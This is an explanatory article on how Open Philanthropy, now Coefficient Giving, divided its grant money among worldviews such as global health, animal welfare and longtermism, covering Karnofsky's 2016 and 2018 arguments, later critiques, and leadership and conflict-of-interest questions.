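# Worldview diversification at Open Philanthropy: who set its cause allocation

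## The funder, its donors and the 2016 case for backing several worldviews

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a philanthropic funder and adviser based in San Francisco. It recommends grants in areas that have little in common, including malaria, the treatment of hens on factory farms, scientific research, pandemics and the risk of great harm from advanced AI. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that these grants totaled over $1 billion in 2025, more than in any previous year.

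Open Philanthropy funds work on many problems, so it has to decide how much each one gets. Its policy, worldview diversification, is to put significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. A worldview here means a set of highly debatable moral, factual and methodological beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation at the time, explained the reasons in a December 2016 essay. The essay argues for dividing resources among several worldviews but doesn't say how much each should get, so someone still had to choose the amounts.

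### The people and the money

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs at a hedge fund to start GiveWell in 2007. GiveWell looks for charities with strong evidence that they help many people at low cost. A few years later the two met Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, and her partner Dustin Moskovitz, who had left Facebook to start the software company Asana. In 2011 the couple founded Good Ventures, their foundation, intending to give away the vast majority of their wealth, as they recall in *Our Story*. That same year GiveWell opened GiveWell Labs, a research arm that could consider any cause. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and shortened its name to Open Philanthropy in late 2019, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. Its separation from GiveWell took effect on 1 June 2017.

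Karnofsky wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017) that the new company would "employ staff, not make grants directly". Its staff investigate and recommend grants, while other entities own the money and award it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* names the Good Ventures Foundation among those entities, along with donor-advised funds and two affiliated non-profits. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Tuna. It has given away more than $5 billion under this arrangement and remains the main source of money, though other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025.

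However, the adviser is not independent of its donors. The company's first board consisted of Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld, Berger and Karnofsky. Karnofsky left the organisation in April 2024 and is no longer on the board, which Tuna chairs. The other members remain, so the two donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, hold half the seats. Berger joined the organisation to research global public health and was at first a bit sceptical of its interest in AI, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He shared the top post with Karnofsky from 2021 and now holds it alone.

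Tuna also reviewed individual grants. Karnofsky described the procedure on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in Wiblin and Harris's *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018). The programme officer, the specialist in charge of a cause, wrote up each proposal for review by Karnofsky and Tuna, who was then the organisation's president. Half of an officer's grants by value had to convince both of them. Another 40% had only to look reasonable, and the last 10% were approved within 24 hours unless either of them saw a serious problem. These rules gave specialists considerable freedom within a cause but did not determine the size of its budget.

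The choice of causes depended heavily on Karnofsky's opinions, and he was open about it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), three months before the essay on worldviews, he wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate on the risks of advanced AI, and that this was a major reason the organisation took up the subject. He thought it proper for leaders' views to carry that much weight. Tuna's account, ten years later, fits his. She told Stanford PACS that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health, and that on AI she relied on colleagues she trusted.

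### The case for picking one worldview

Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) opens with the case against the policy it defends: a funder that wants to do as much good as possible, and does not mind the risk of doing none, should back whatever has the highest expected value. Expected value is the average of an action's possible results, each weighted by its probability. Karnofsky accepted this indifference to risk, which economists call risk neutrality, as the organisation's aim. Investors spread their money because losing everything would ruin them, but a foundation whose grants all fail suffers no equivalent of bankruptcy.

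He then compared two kinds of grant. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, could prevent the loss of one year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to make companies give up caged eggs spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, or one for each cent. For someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. They do 100 to 1,000 times as much for someone who values people 10 to 100 times as much as hens, and no good for someone who thinks hens do not suffer in a way that matters.

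The two grants do about equal good only if a human year is worth roughly 10,000 hen-years. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true value fell in so narrow a range, so one grant is probably far better than the other, though nobody knows which. Even a 1% chance that the hen grant does 10,000 times as much good as the bed nets puts it ahead a hundredfold in expectation. A funder who followed this reasoning strictly would give its whole budget to one cause.

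### Diminishing returns and the ten worldviews

Karnofsky's answer has two premises, one of which is unusually deep uncertainty. He believed that any of several worldviews might be the best guide, and that thinking more carefully about known facts could be enough to show which. Part of his evidence was that intelligent people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it. The uncertainty also covered method. Someone may agree that the far future matters most and still prefer to do measurable good today, because they think nobody can predict effects so distant.

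The other premise is that returns diminish strongly. He judged that in a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities and help the field grow. His rough intuition was that beyond that, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. He made an exception for cash transfers to poor households, which can absorb very large sums with little loss of effect.

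Uncertainty alone would not have justified splitting the money between worldviews. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through a model in which each extra dollar to a cause does as much good as the one before. A funder that maximises expected value then gives everything to the cause with the best average prospects, however unsure it is. In this model, a split requires either an aversion to risk or a rule that guards against the worst case. Karnofsky had given up both by adopting risk neutrality, so his case for a split depends on diminishing returns.

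His example has ten worldviews, the best of which is five times as good as each of the others. The funder has ten standard budgets, each of which does one unit of good in an ordinary worldview. If it spreads them evenly, it gets 5 units from the best worldview and 1 from each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If it puts all ten into the best worldview, it gets 10 units, only double what a single budget would do there, so spreading does 1.4 times as much good.

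The result depends on how much better the best worldview is than the others. If it is *k* times as good as each of them, spreading yields *k* + 9 and concentrating yields 2*k*. The two are equal at *k* = 9, and concentrating yields more above that.

| Best worldview compared with each of the others | All ten budgets on the best | One budget on each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as good | 10 | 14 |
| 9 times as good | 18 | 18 |
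| 20 times as good | 40 | 29 |
| 100 times as good | 200 | 109 |

The result also depends on the assumed rate of diminishing returns. If ten times the money did three times the good, concentration would do more good than diversification at any ratio above 4.5 to one. That would reverse the result in Karnofsky's own five-to-one case, with concentration producing 15 units of good and diversification 14.

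Both columns describe extreme policies, but a funder can also give one worldview a larger share without giving it everything. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good, at any scale, the best division in the five-to-one case gives the favoured worldview 10/19 of the money, just over half, and yields almost 16 units. At a hundred to one, the same assumption gives the favoured worldview about 99%, and the other nine divide the rest. Diminishing returns on this pattern always justify giving something to every worldview. Whether that amount is enough for a programme or only a token depends on how the worldviews compare, and Karnofsky had no estimates of that.

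He did consider that the estimates might be badly wrong. Suppose one of the ten worldviews, but nobody knows which, is worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. An even spread always includes the 1,000-unit worldview and yields at least 1,008 units. Concentrating on one worldview has a one in ten chance of picking it and yields about 208 on average, so spreading now looks nearly five times as good. But this assumes that each worldview is equally likely to be the valuable one. Someone who thinks they know which one it is will conclude from the same curve that concentrating is better.

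### The longtermist objection

Longtermism is the view that grants should be judged mainly by their effect on the long-run future of civilization, because so many people might live in that future that slightly improving its prospects can outweigh almost any benefit to people alive now. Karnofsky noted that some longtermists would keep to this view even if the chance that their arguments were misguided exceeded 99%, because the value at stake if they were right is so great. For them, the ratio between the best worldview and the rest is far higher than nine. Karnofsky conceded that if one worldview's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude, that probably outweighs diminishing returns.

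He denied that the ratio is so large. All things considered, including doubts about using expected value to model the problem, he tended to regard the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark". He said he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally, and compared it to an idea of his own from GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014).

A sequence thinker, as he defines it, multiplies best guesses together in a single model and accepts the answer. A cluster thinker consults several models and limits the influence of each according to how robust it is, meaning how likely its conclusion is to survive better information. He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might slightly improve the odds of space colonization. The sequence thinker cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, leaving 1/8,000 of it, but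 still prefers that charity because the original estimate was so large. The cluster thinker counts the same estimate as one weak point in the space charity's favour and chooses the vaccines. A cluster thinker gives a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

This answers the longtermist, but it depends on the ballpark premise, which is a judgement about how much such calculations should count. Karnofsky gave reasons for cluster thinking: one missing or badly estimated factor can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and successful forecasters tend to combine models. These are reasons to distrust huge ratios in general, but they do not show that the true ratio is below nine, and the essay's own hen calculation had just produced ratios of 100 to 10,000. A reader who trusts such calculations more than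 Karnofsky did can accept every other step and still put all the money in one place. Karnofsky was moving a little in that direction. In September 2016 he had written that he had become more interested in simple arguments with surprising implications and no clear flaw.

Berger defended the policy with even less theory in a later interview, excerpted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*. He called the internal logic of many causes compelling but "a little bit totalizing". He said that assigning probabilities to views about chickens and multiplying leads to spending either everything or nothing on them, and both seemed misguided to him. He did not consider the lack of a rigorous philosophical defence a devastating objection.

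### An agreement behind the veil of ignorance

Karnofsky also made a separate argument that avoids comparing worldviews. He suspected that some of them are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure the good each would do. He pictured the worldviews as people with different values who must agree on how to use resources before any of them knows who will be rich. This resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", though Karnofsky noted that his version differs. He thought the parties might well agree that whoever ended up with vastly more than the rest should fund everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns.

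The earlier numbers show why they would agree. Suppose one person in ten receives all ten budgets. Without an agreement, the winner gets 2 units of what they care about and the others get nothing, so each person's expectation beforehand is 0.2. With the agreement, everyone gets 1 unit for certain. This is half of what the winner would otherwise get, but five times what each person could expect beforehand. If returns did not diminish, the winner would get 10 units, the expectation would be 1 either way, and a risk-neutral person would have no reason to agree. The bargain therefore still needs diminishing returns, but not the ballpark premise.

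The veil of ignorance argument doesn't settle which worldviews to include. Karnofsky described the choice between worldviews as a choice of which people "we most identify and sympathize with", and the policy covers only worldviews that the funder finds highly plausible. People behind a real veil would be unlikely to let whoever turned out to be rich decide whose values count. He called the principle a rough outline, and it works best as a reason for a funder already undecided between a few worldviews to keep all of them.

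### Practical benefits and an unfinished method

The remaining arguments concern how a foundation operates. Staff and knowledge take years to build up, so an organisation with both in several fields can expand quickly in whichever one later looks best. Karnofsky called this option value, and thought it very possible that in ten years some worldview other than the current favourite would look much stronger. A broad organisation can also serve donors whose best guesses differ from its own. Lessons carry over between fields, which is useful because some, such as criminal justice reform, give quicker feedback than work on global catastrophes. And a funder that makes long-shot grants in ten fields can hope for at least one success, from which it can learn something about its own judgement. Karnofsky restricted the case to large funders, and thought that someone giving $100,000 a year, or highly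 confident in one cause, should not diversify in this way.

None of this determines how to divide the money, as Karnofsky said. Open Philanthropy had no detailed framework for doing so, and it had not settled which worldviews it found most compelling or how to weigh them against each other. In practice it funded each cause until returns seemed to fall sharply, or until the money would clearly do more good elsewhere. Staff roughly compared grants with cash transfers where they could and otherwise relied on rules of thumb. They accepted "reasonably strong" proposals in the most promising or neglected causes and looked for "very strong" ones in others.

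The method worked because there was enough money that causes did not have to compete for it. In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Open Philanthropy expected to keep granting $100 million or more a year, and Karnofsky wrote that the funds covered every proposal that met the standard. The division of money in 2016 was therefore largely a by-product of which causes the leaders had chosen, whom they had managed to hire and what those people proposed. Open Philanthropy did not seriously consider what percentage each worldview should get until its 2018 plan.

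### The restatement of 2025

Nine years later the organisation rewrote the argument for a wider group of donors. Klemin announced the new text in the *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* (2025) on 19 December, a month after the organisation changed its name. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and an Animal-Inclusive worldview. Karnofsky had given only examples. The new text keeps much of the 2016 case, including the comparison with investors and the benefits of flexibility, but drops the ten-worldview calculation and the veil of ignorance.

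The order of the arguments has changed too. In 2016 the expected-value argument came first, and incommensurability was a doubt about whether such calculations made sense. Coefficient Giving now calls moral pluralism, the idea that no neutral standpoint exists from which to rank value systems, the most compelling reason to diversify, and puts diminishing returns second. In the explainer, it concedes that the expected-value argument weakens if one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger. It replies that deep incommensurability means this is not the case, whereas the 2016 argument relied on the ballpark premise.

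That is a stronger reply to the longtermist, who cannot claim a ratio of a million to one if no ratio exists. The organisation acknowledges that the position is contested in philosophy. It also removes the only quantity anyone could have used to calculate the shares. Coefficient Giving says that it generally allocates according to how credible or well supported it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any single standard. It claims no "precise formula". The explainer does not give a credibility figure for any of the four worldviews or name the people who judge their credibility.

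## The 2018 plan to divide money into buckets

In January 2018 Karnofsky published an update for Open Philanthropy on how much money each worldview should get, a question his 2016 essay had left open. He proposed dividing the available capital into buckets, each with its own standard for judging grants, and gave rough sizes for some. He called the approach tentative and thought a detailed version could take many years. He wanted at least a rough answer before annual giving grew, because raising a cause's budget is much easier than cutting it.

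### One measure or several buckets

Karnofsky used the term "default approach" for dividing money between causes by picking one measure of good, such as lives improved per dollar, and funding whatever scores best until its returns fall. Open Philanthropy's practice had been close to this. In a conference interview, EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, he explained that a grant used to have to beat giving the same money to GiveDirectly. That charity tries to get $90 of every $100 to a poor household and could absorb almost unlimited sums.

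He now thought that two unanswerable questions decided the result of any such comparison. One is how much animals count. The other is how much weight to give to people who will exist only if civilization survives. He defined a worldview by each combination of answers:

- A longtermist needs some comfort with speculative reasoning, and usually believes that creating a happy life has at least 1% of the value of making an existing life happy.
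- A near-termist counts benefits that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years, or caps the number of future people who count at 10 to 100 times today's population. The human-centric version gives animals no weight.
- The animal-inclusive near-termist gives most of the relevant fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of a person's weight.

Longtermists can also disagree about animals, but Karnofsky thought this disagreement hardly affected which grants they would choose, so he expected them to need only one bucket.

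Karnofsky had four objections to a common measure. The most technical is that the result can depend on the unit. Suppose a funder sees a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a person and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, and animal charities come out far ahead. Measured in chicken lives, a person is worth either 100 chickens or, if chickens count for nothing, an astronomical number. The average is then astronomical, and human charities come out ahead, even though the funder's beliefs are the same. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

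Karnofsky also thought that using the common measure assumed that people who distrust it are wrong. Someone may ignore animals because they think guesses about moral weight are too flimsy to act on. A funder who assigns that doubt a probability and multiplies it by more guesses has already rejected it. He did not apply this argument to people who are simply sure that animals have no morally relevant consciousness. He considered that a factual claim without good evidence, and thought ordinary probabilities could account for it.

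His practical objection was that nearly everything might go into one cause, a danger the 2016 essay had also raised. If that cause was farm animals, Open Philanthropy's hopes of influencing other donors would depend on a very small field. If it was the long-run future, most of the results would be unobservable, and the staff would have trouble learning from them or building a track record.

### The outlier opportunity

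The last objection comes from a hypothetical case. A funder has $100 million to divide between cage-free campaigns, which improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and GiveWell's top charities, which improve one human year for every $500. If improving a chicken-year is worth 0.5% as much as improving a human year, a dollar spent on the campaigns does as much good as improving five human years. A dollar spent on the charities improves 1/500 of a human year, so the campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective.

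The funder then finds a neglected treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million, or two human years per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than the usual human opportunity but only 40% as good as the campaigns, so on the common measure the funder should turn it down.

Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for paying for it. The animals would lose 1% of the good the $100 million could do for them, while people would gain as much as $1 billion would buy at GiveWell's usual cost-effectiveness. He proposed a general principle that a funder who finds two worldviews highly plausible, and is deeply uncertain between them, should accept a loss that is modest and ordinary by one worldview's standards in return for a gain that is huge and unusual by the other's. This rule doesn't require an exchange rate between chickens and people, because it compares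 each gain or loss with what is normal for that worldview.

He admitted it was unclear how to apply the principle. One suggestion was that the first money spent on any worldview might count as an outlier, since it pays for staff who can find the very best grants and advise other donors. That supports a minimum budget for each worldview, but not any particular share above it.

### What was to set the shares

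The simplest alternative to a common measure is to split the money equally. Karnofsky called this "blunt and unprincipled" but used it as a starting point to be adjusted for several considerations.

The most direct of these was credence, meaning how likely a worldview is to be right. Karnofsky suggested estimating the probability that one would endorse the worldview after long reflection. Another was the total value at stake. In his example, a funder gives worldview A 80% credence and worldview B 20%, but B's best grants would do 1,000 times as much good if B is right. Dividing by credence gives B 20% of the money. The expected value of B's grants, however, is 250 times that of A's, so the default approach gives B everything. He expected to settle somewhere in between, but had no rule for deciding where. Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the same two methods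 three years later in 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She called both reasonable, and said that most ways of comparing the stakes would send all the money to longtermist work.

The shares could also reflect deals between the worldviews, which Karnofsky again treated as people. A longtermist and a near-termist might agree that the longtermist gets extra money if the risk of civilization collapsing within a century proves to be above one level, and the near-termist gets extra if it is below another. Both could expect to gain, since each would have more money when it was most useful to them. He extended this to "fairness agreements", deals that the parties would have made behind the veil of ignorance and that the funder now honours. Under such an agreement, longtermist work gets more money if catastrophic risks turn out to be worse, or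 easier to reduce, than one would have guessed before studying them.

Such agreements would direct money towards unusually good opportunities without a common unit of value. But they depend on what someone would have expected before looking into the matter, and people who already know the answer will reconstruct that expectation differently. Karnofsky said he was "quite unsettled" about how to identify them in practice.

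For practical reasons, he also wanted a science programme and a policy programme large enough to attract good staff and advisers, even if some of their grants were not the best by any worldview's standard.

### The expected amounts

| Purpose | Amount Karnofsky expected to recommend |
|---|---|
| Longtermist work, mainly on global catastrophic risks | At least 50% of all available capital |
| "Straightforward charity", mainly GiveWell's recommendations | About 10% of all available capital |
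| Policy | At least $50 million a year for at least five years |
| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year for at least five years |
| Farm animal welfare | A substantial amount, no lower than the current budget |

The longtermist share was the largest even though Karnofsky's own intuitions leaned against the population ethics behind it. He thought there was over a 10% chance that he would eventually change his mind, and if he did, preventing extinction might be worth at least a trillion times more than a count of present lives suggests. He also believed that advanced AI might make this an unusually good time to influence the future, and that other philanthropists were neglecting the opportunity. He took longtermism more seriously partly because the people he considered most thoughtful about effective altruism tended to favour it.

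The 10% for straightforward charity, one of the plan's few definite percentages, did not come from any of the three worldviews. Karnofsky felt that someone giving away billions should spend a significant part of it on plainly helping people in need, without exotic assumptions. Less than 1% seemed clearly too little to him, and more than 50% too much if other grants could do far more good. He thought such giving would show people that the organisation had the right values. The other board members, including the two donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, mostly did not share that reasoning but strongly shared the intuition, and Karnofsky thought they would agree that it guarded against self-deception.

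Open Philanthropy set aside 5% of each year's giving for straightforward charity, plus a flexible part, another 5% of all its capital, to spend whenever it would do the most good. It let GiveWell choose how fast to spend the flexible part, from about five years to more than 50, and GiveWell chose a pace near the fast end. Open Philanthropy then subtracted GiveWell's other funding, checked that the change from the previous year was not too large, and rounded the result to reach $75 million for the top charities in 2017. Karnofsky (2018) explained in *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* that the same method produced $64 million a year later, when GiveWell now aimed to use up the flexible part within 15 years.

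Each bucket also needed its own test for when to make a grant and when to save the money. Karnofsky told the EA Global audience that his staff had looked for a longtermist equivalent of GiveDirectly, something that could absorb almost any sum, and had provisionally chosen technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic. The staff guessed that this work could absorb over $10 billion and would cost $245 trillion per extinction prevented. Divided among 7 billion people, that is $35,000 per death averted, which Karnofsky considered roughly comparable with GiveWell's charities, though he stressed that the estimate was far less rigorous. The staff did not yet have a similar figure for animal welfare.

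### The staff exercise and the funders' decision

Karnofsky planned to have every interested staff member write down how they would divide the money. They would discuss their differences, and someone would summarise the main disagreements and perhaps calculate the median share for each worldview. The exercise was advisory, and he wrote that "the funders of Good Ventures will make the final call". Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a shorter version for the foundation's readers, gives the same percentages and also describes the exercise as a way to inform the funders.

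Later in 2018, Karnofsky described a table that his staff were filling in, largely with guesses, to prepare for the division. It would show how many chickens and people each sum would help, and how much it would reduce existential risk. But he announced no result. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky reported a decision to keep more money in reserve instead of expanding budgets while the organisation sought more confidence in its priorities. He planned new research into the beliefs behind those priorities, such as the chance of transformative AI by 2036, but little other work on dividing the money. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he wrote that the organisation still needed a method for splitting the money between near-termist and longtermist work.

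In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that Open Philanthropy was splitting its giving across three big buckets and that part of her job was to help decide how much should go into each. Staff may have completed the exercise privately, but Open Philanthropy published no median shares, no summary of disagreements and no decision by the funders based on them. The evidence is consistent with Open Philanthropy having adopted the buckets as categories while still setting their sizes by judgement.

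### The dispute over animals

Karnofsky's plan gave no figure for farm animals, and in 2023 Ariel Simnegar argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that they were getting far too little. By his count, they received an average of 17% of Open Philanthropy's near-termist money each year, and he wanted that share to rise over several years towards a majority. He used moral weights from Rethink Priorities, a research group that Open Philanthropy had paid to study how much the welfare of different animals counts. Combined with calculations by Vasco Grilo, these weights implied that cage-free campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

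Simnegar tested how far someone would have to depart from Rethink's assumptions to avoid his conclusion. If pleasure and pain are 1% of what matters in a human life, the advantage falls from 1,000 to 10. It also falls to 10 if a person's welfare counts 100 times as much as an equal amount of a hen's, simply because the person is human. Combining the 1% figure with a tenfold preference for humans eliminates the advantage. He found these positions hard to defend and asked Open Philanthropy whether it held them.

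Emily Oehlsen, who led grantmaking for Global Health and Wellbeing, replied that Open Philanthropy's own estimates put the gap within a factor of 10, which she considered well within the margin of error. She gave three reasons for the difference. The best campaigns already had funding, so the next grant would be only about a fifth as cost-effective as the average the critics used. Grilo's analysis implied a much wider welfare range, the distance between the best and worst lives an animal can have. Open Philanthropy's moral weights, which were based in part on earlier work by its researcher Luke Muehlhauser, were also lower than Rethink's.

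Getting from 1,000 to 10 requires at least a 100-fold reduction. The weaker opportunities account for a factor of 5, which leaves a factor of 20 or more to come mainly from the welfare range and the moral weights. Outsiders could not check this part of the estimate, which mattered most, because Oehlsen did not publish either figure. She said she did not want people to read too much into such uncertain numbers.

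She also explained that global health and farm animal welfare each had its own bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness for a grant. Open Philanthropy tried to equalise returns within each area, but it had not focused on comparing the two and was unsure whether it should equalise returns between them. If human and animal welfare are incommensurable, as Karnofsky had suggested, a thousandfold gap in cost-effectiveness is no more of a problem than a tenfold one. If they are comparable, even a fivefold advantage for animals is a reason to move some money. Uncertainty about the estimate can justify moving it slowly, but it does not justify the existing division. Oehlsen said that if Open Philanthropy decided it should equalise returns between the areas, a large and well-established gap would probably change the allocation, and that staff would need plenty of notice.

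The argument about Rethink's numbers raised Karnofsky's problem with units again. Carl Shulman, a researcher who said he was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, objected in the discussion under Oehlsen's reply that Rethink had in effect fixed the value of a human and expressed the value of other animals as fractions of it. In his example, there is a 1% chance that an elephant matters a million times as much as a fruit fly, and otherwise they matter equally. If the fly's value is fixed at 1, the elephant is worth about 10,000 on average, but if the elephant's value is fixed at 1, the fly is worth 0.99 and the two look almost equal. Shulman concluded that the method had largely determined Rethink's results in advance.

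Rethink's researchers answered that the uncertainty runs in both directions, since more intelligent animals might need less intense pain to guide their behaviour. They still thought the approach was worth developing and promised to revisit the problem. Shulman's objection weakens the 1,000-fold figure more than the case for funding animal welfare. He favoured more animal welfare work over Open Philanthropy's other near-termist grants, because so few other funders supported it.

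### Fixed budgets and missed trades

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, made another criticism, which applies however much a chicken is worth. If a funder gives each cause a fixed amount every year, it pays different prices for the same good as the opportunities in each cause change. Suppose an extra $1 million would buy 10 units of good for people or 2 for animals this year, and 4 for people or 6 for animals next year. Moving $1 million from animals to people this year and back next year would yield 6 more units for people and 4 more for animals, without changing the total spent on either cause.

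Karnofsky's deals between worldviews were meant to capture gains of this sort, and Sempere acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's scheme was probably more sophisticated than the one he described. But Karnofsky had also said he wanted stable budgets, which specialists could plan around and which would mean nobody had to compare every grant with grants in fields they did not know. Sempere regarded trading as a patch, because the exchange rate would depend on how well each side negotiated. He preferred to estimate the relative value of different causes directly, though he conceded that this was not yet possible and that estimates for longtermist work were especially crude.

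Several commenters on *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* defended the buckets. One noted that a funder with a single worldview and a fixed annual budget would miss the same gains, and could recover them by moving money between years. Lending between worldviews is riskier. If advocates of AI safety become more alarmed every year, they might keep borrowing from the animal budget and never repay it. The separate bucket exists partly in case they are wrong. Another commenter pointed out that organisations cannot operate on $100 million one year, $20 million the next and $300 million the year after. Sempere suggested rebalancing every few years instead, which would keep most of the stability.

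He also raised an extreme case in which only one koala is left alive and the whole animal budget goes to it. A commenter replied that this confuses a cause with a worldview, because someone with an animal-inclusive worldview also cares about people and would spend the money on them. The reply is a good defence of the buckets as Karnofsky designed them in 2018, but a weaker one of the arrangement Oehlsen described, in which farm animal welfare and human-centred work had separate bars.

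Finally, Sempere argued that the money came from essentially one person, and that it would be surprising if that person, on reflection, wanted to forgo such gains. A commenter replied that one person can hold several worldviews at once, and that dividing money between them was close to how he would reason if asked what he valued.

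## Two chief executives, their researchers and the 2022–2023 review

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy promoted Berger to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky. Karnofsky kept the longtermist causes, and Berger, who already led most of the others, took charge of the rest. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky described the promotion as recognising an existing division of labour. Both reported directly to the board, so neither answered to the other.

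| | Karnofsky: longtermism | Berger: Global Health and Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Main causes | Advanced AI, biosecurity, and increasing the number of people who work to safeguard the long-run future | Global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform |
| Question about each grant | How much does it raise the chance of a very long-lasting, positive future? | How much does it increase health or wellbeing worldwide? |
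| Evidence | Often thin | More weight on precedent and track record, with some long shots in policy and science |
| Time before results show | Decades or more for some key premises | Usually about ten years |

The 2018 plan described three worldviews, but the new structure had only two portfolios. Farm animals, which had their own worldview in the plan, became one of Berger's causes. Karnofsky gave each portfolio its own research on what to fund, but in his announcement he did not assign anyone to compare the two.

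Staff also renamed Berger's portfolio Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW). Berger recalled in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* that they had first called it "short-termism" and then "near-termism", names that defined it only by contrast with longtermism. Karnofsky thought "near-termism" wrongly suggested that the work did not value future generations. Staff surveyed people inside and outside the organisation before choosing the new name, which describes what the grants aim to improve.

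### Berger's case for his portfolio

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Berger's main argument was the practical one that a donor can save many lives cheaply or change harmful policies, learn from the results along the way, and plausibly see afterwards that the work made a difference. He did not think helping people sooner was better in itself. Like longtermists, he was willing to bet on expected value, but he wanted to pull back from such bets earlier than they typically would. He attributed this to cluster thinking, Karnofsky's term for limiting the influence of any single argument, and said the two sides differed more over how to reason under uncertainty than over values.

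Berger gave several examples of how feedback helps. Money for cage-free campaigns had grown more than tenfold because funders could see the early ones succeed. Trials can show that a new insecticide makes bed nets 20% more effective. If the US prison population had grown after five years of grants for criminal justice reform, he would have had a reason to question the grants. He suspected that these benefits compound, and that longtermists lose more by working without them than they might assume. His interviewer pointed out that longtermist work gets some feedback, since engineers who correct faults in existing AI systems soon learn whether they have succeeded. Berger agreed and said he wanted to see more such work.

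He admitted that nobody can predict the long-term effects of global health grants either. Someone who saved a neighbour's life 10,000 years ago might have done most of their good by speeding up history very slightly, so that perhaps a hundred more people are alive today. He took this as a reason to be modest about every cause, including his own.

Berger thought that longtermist recommendations tended to become either bland or hard to defend as reliably good. Even so, he said in The Browser's *Alexander Berger On Philanthrophic Opportunities And Normal Awesome Altruism* that in Karnofsky's job he would continue the work on AI, biosecurity and the longtermist community. He would lean slightly towards projects that look worthwhile from several worldviews. His view mattered more two years later, when he took charge of both portfolios.

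### Karnofsky's ties to AI companies

Karnofsky oversaw the AI grants while people close to him worked at AI companies. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, and Karnofsky was to join its board. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed on the grant page that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

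By 2023 Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, was president of Anthropic, an AI company she had co-founded. In the discussion below *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* (Karnofsky 2023), he wrote that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. He said he regularly opened meetings by disclosing this conflict of interest.

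Open Philanthropy's general policy requires staff who investigate grants to list such relationships. Open Philanthropy may then ask them to tell the other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the investigation. These rules cover individual grants. The legal team decides how to handle other conflicts, which would include one over the budget of a whole cause. The disclosures show that Karnofsky, the leader who did most to make AI a priority, had a family stake in the industry, but they do not show that his ties affected the AI budget.

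### What the researchers contributed

In 2019, Open Philanthropy began the research Karnofsky had planned into the beliefs behind its choice of causes. It called this work "worldview investigations", and Nick Beckstead led it at first. Staff were to set out the arguments for and against each belief so that outsiders could criticise them. Karnofsky said it would be a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's views.

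Three researchers worked on AI. Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers might be able to afford to train transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Tom Davidson studied how soon such systems might arrive and how quickly they might improve afterward. Joe Carlsmith examined the chance that AI systems would seek power in ways that lead to catastrophe. Their work is relevant to how much good longtermist money can do and how urgently it should be spent.

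It is harder to show that their reports changed how money was allocated. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger listed Davidson's model of AI progress among the year's research but did not connect it with the decision to revisit the division between portfolios. A year later he explained that some colleagues had already thought the recent breakthroughs likely, while the breakthroughs themselves had led him to expect more from AI. The reports may well have shaped those colleagues' expectations, but that is an inference.

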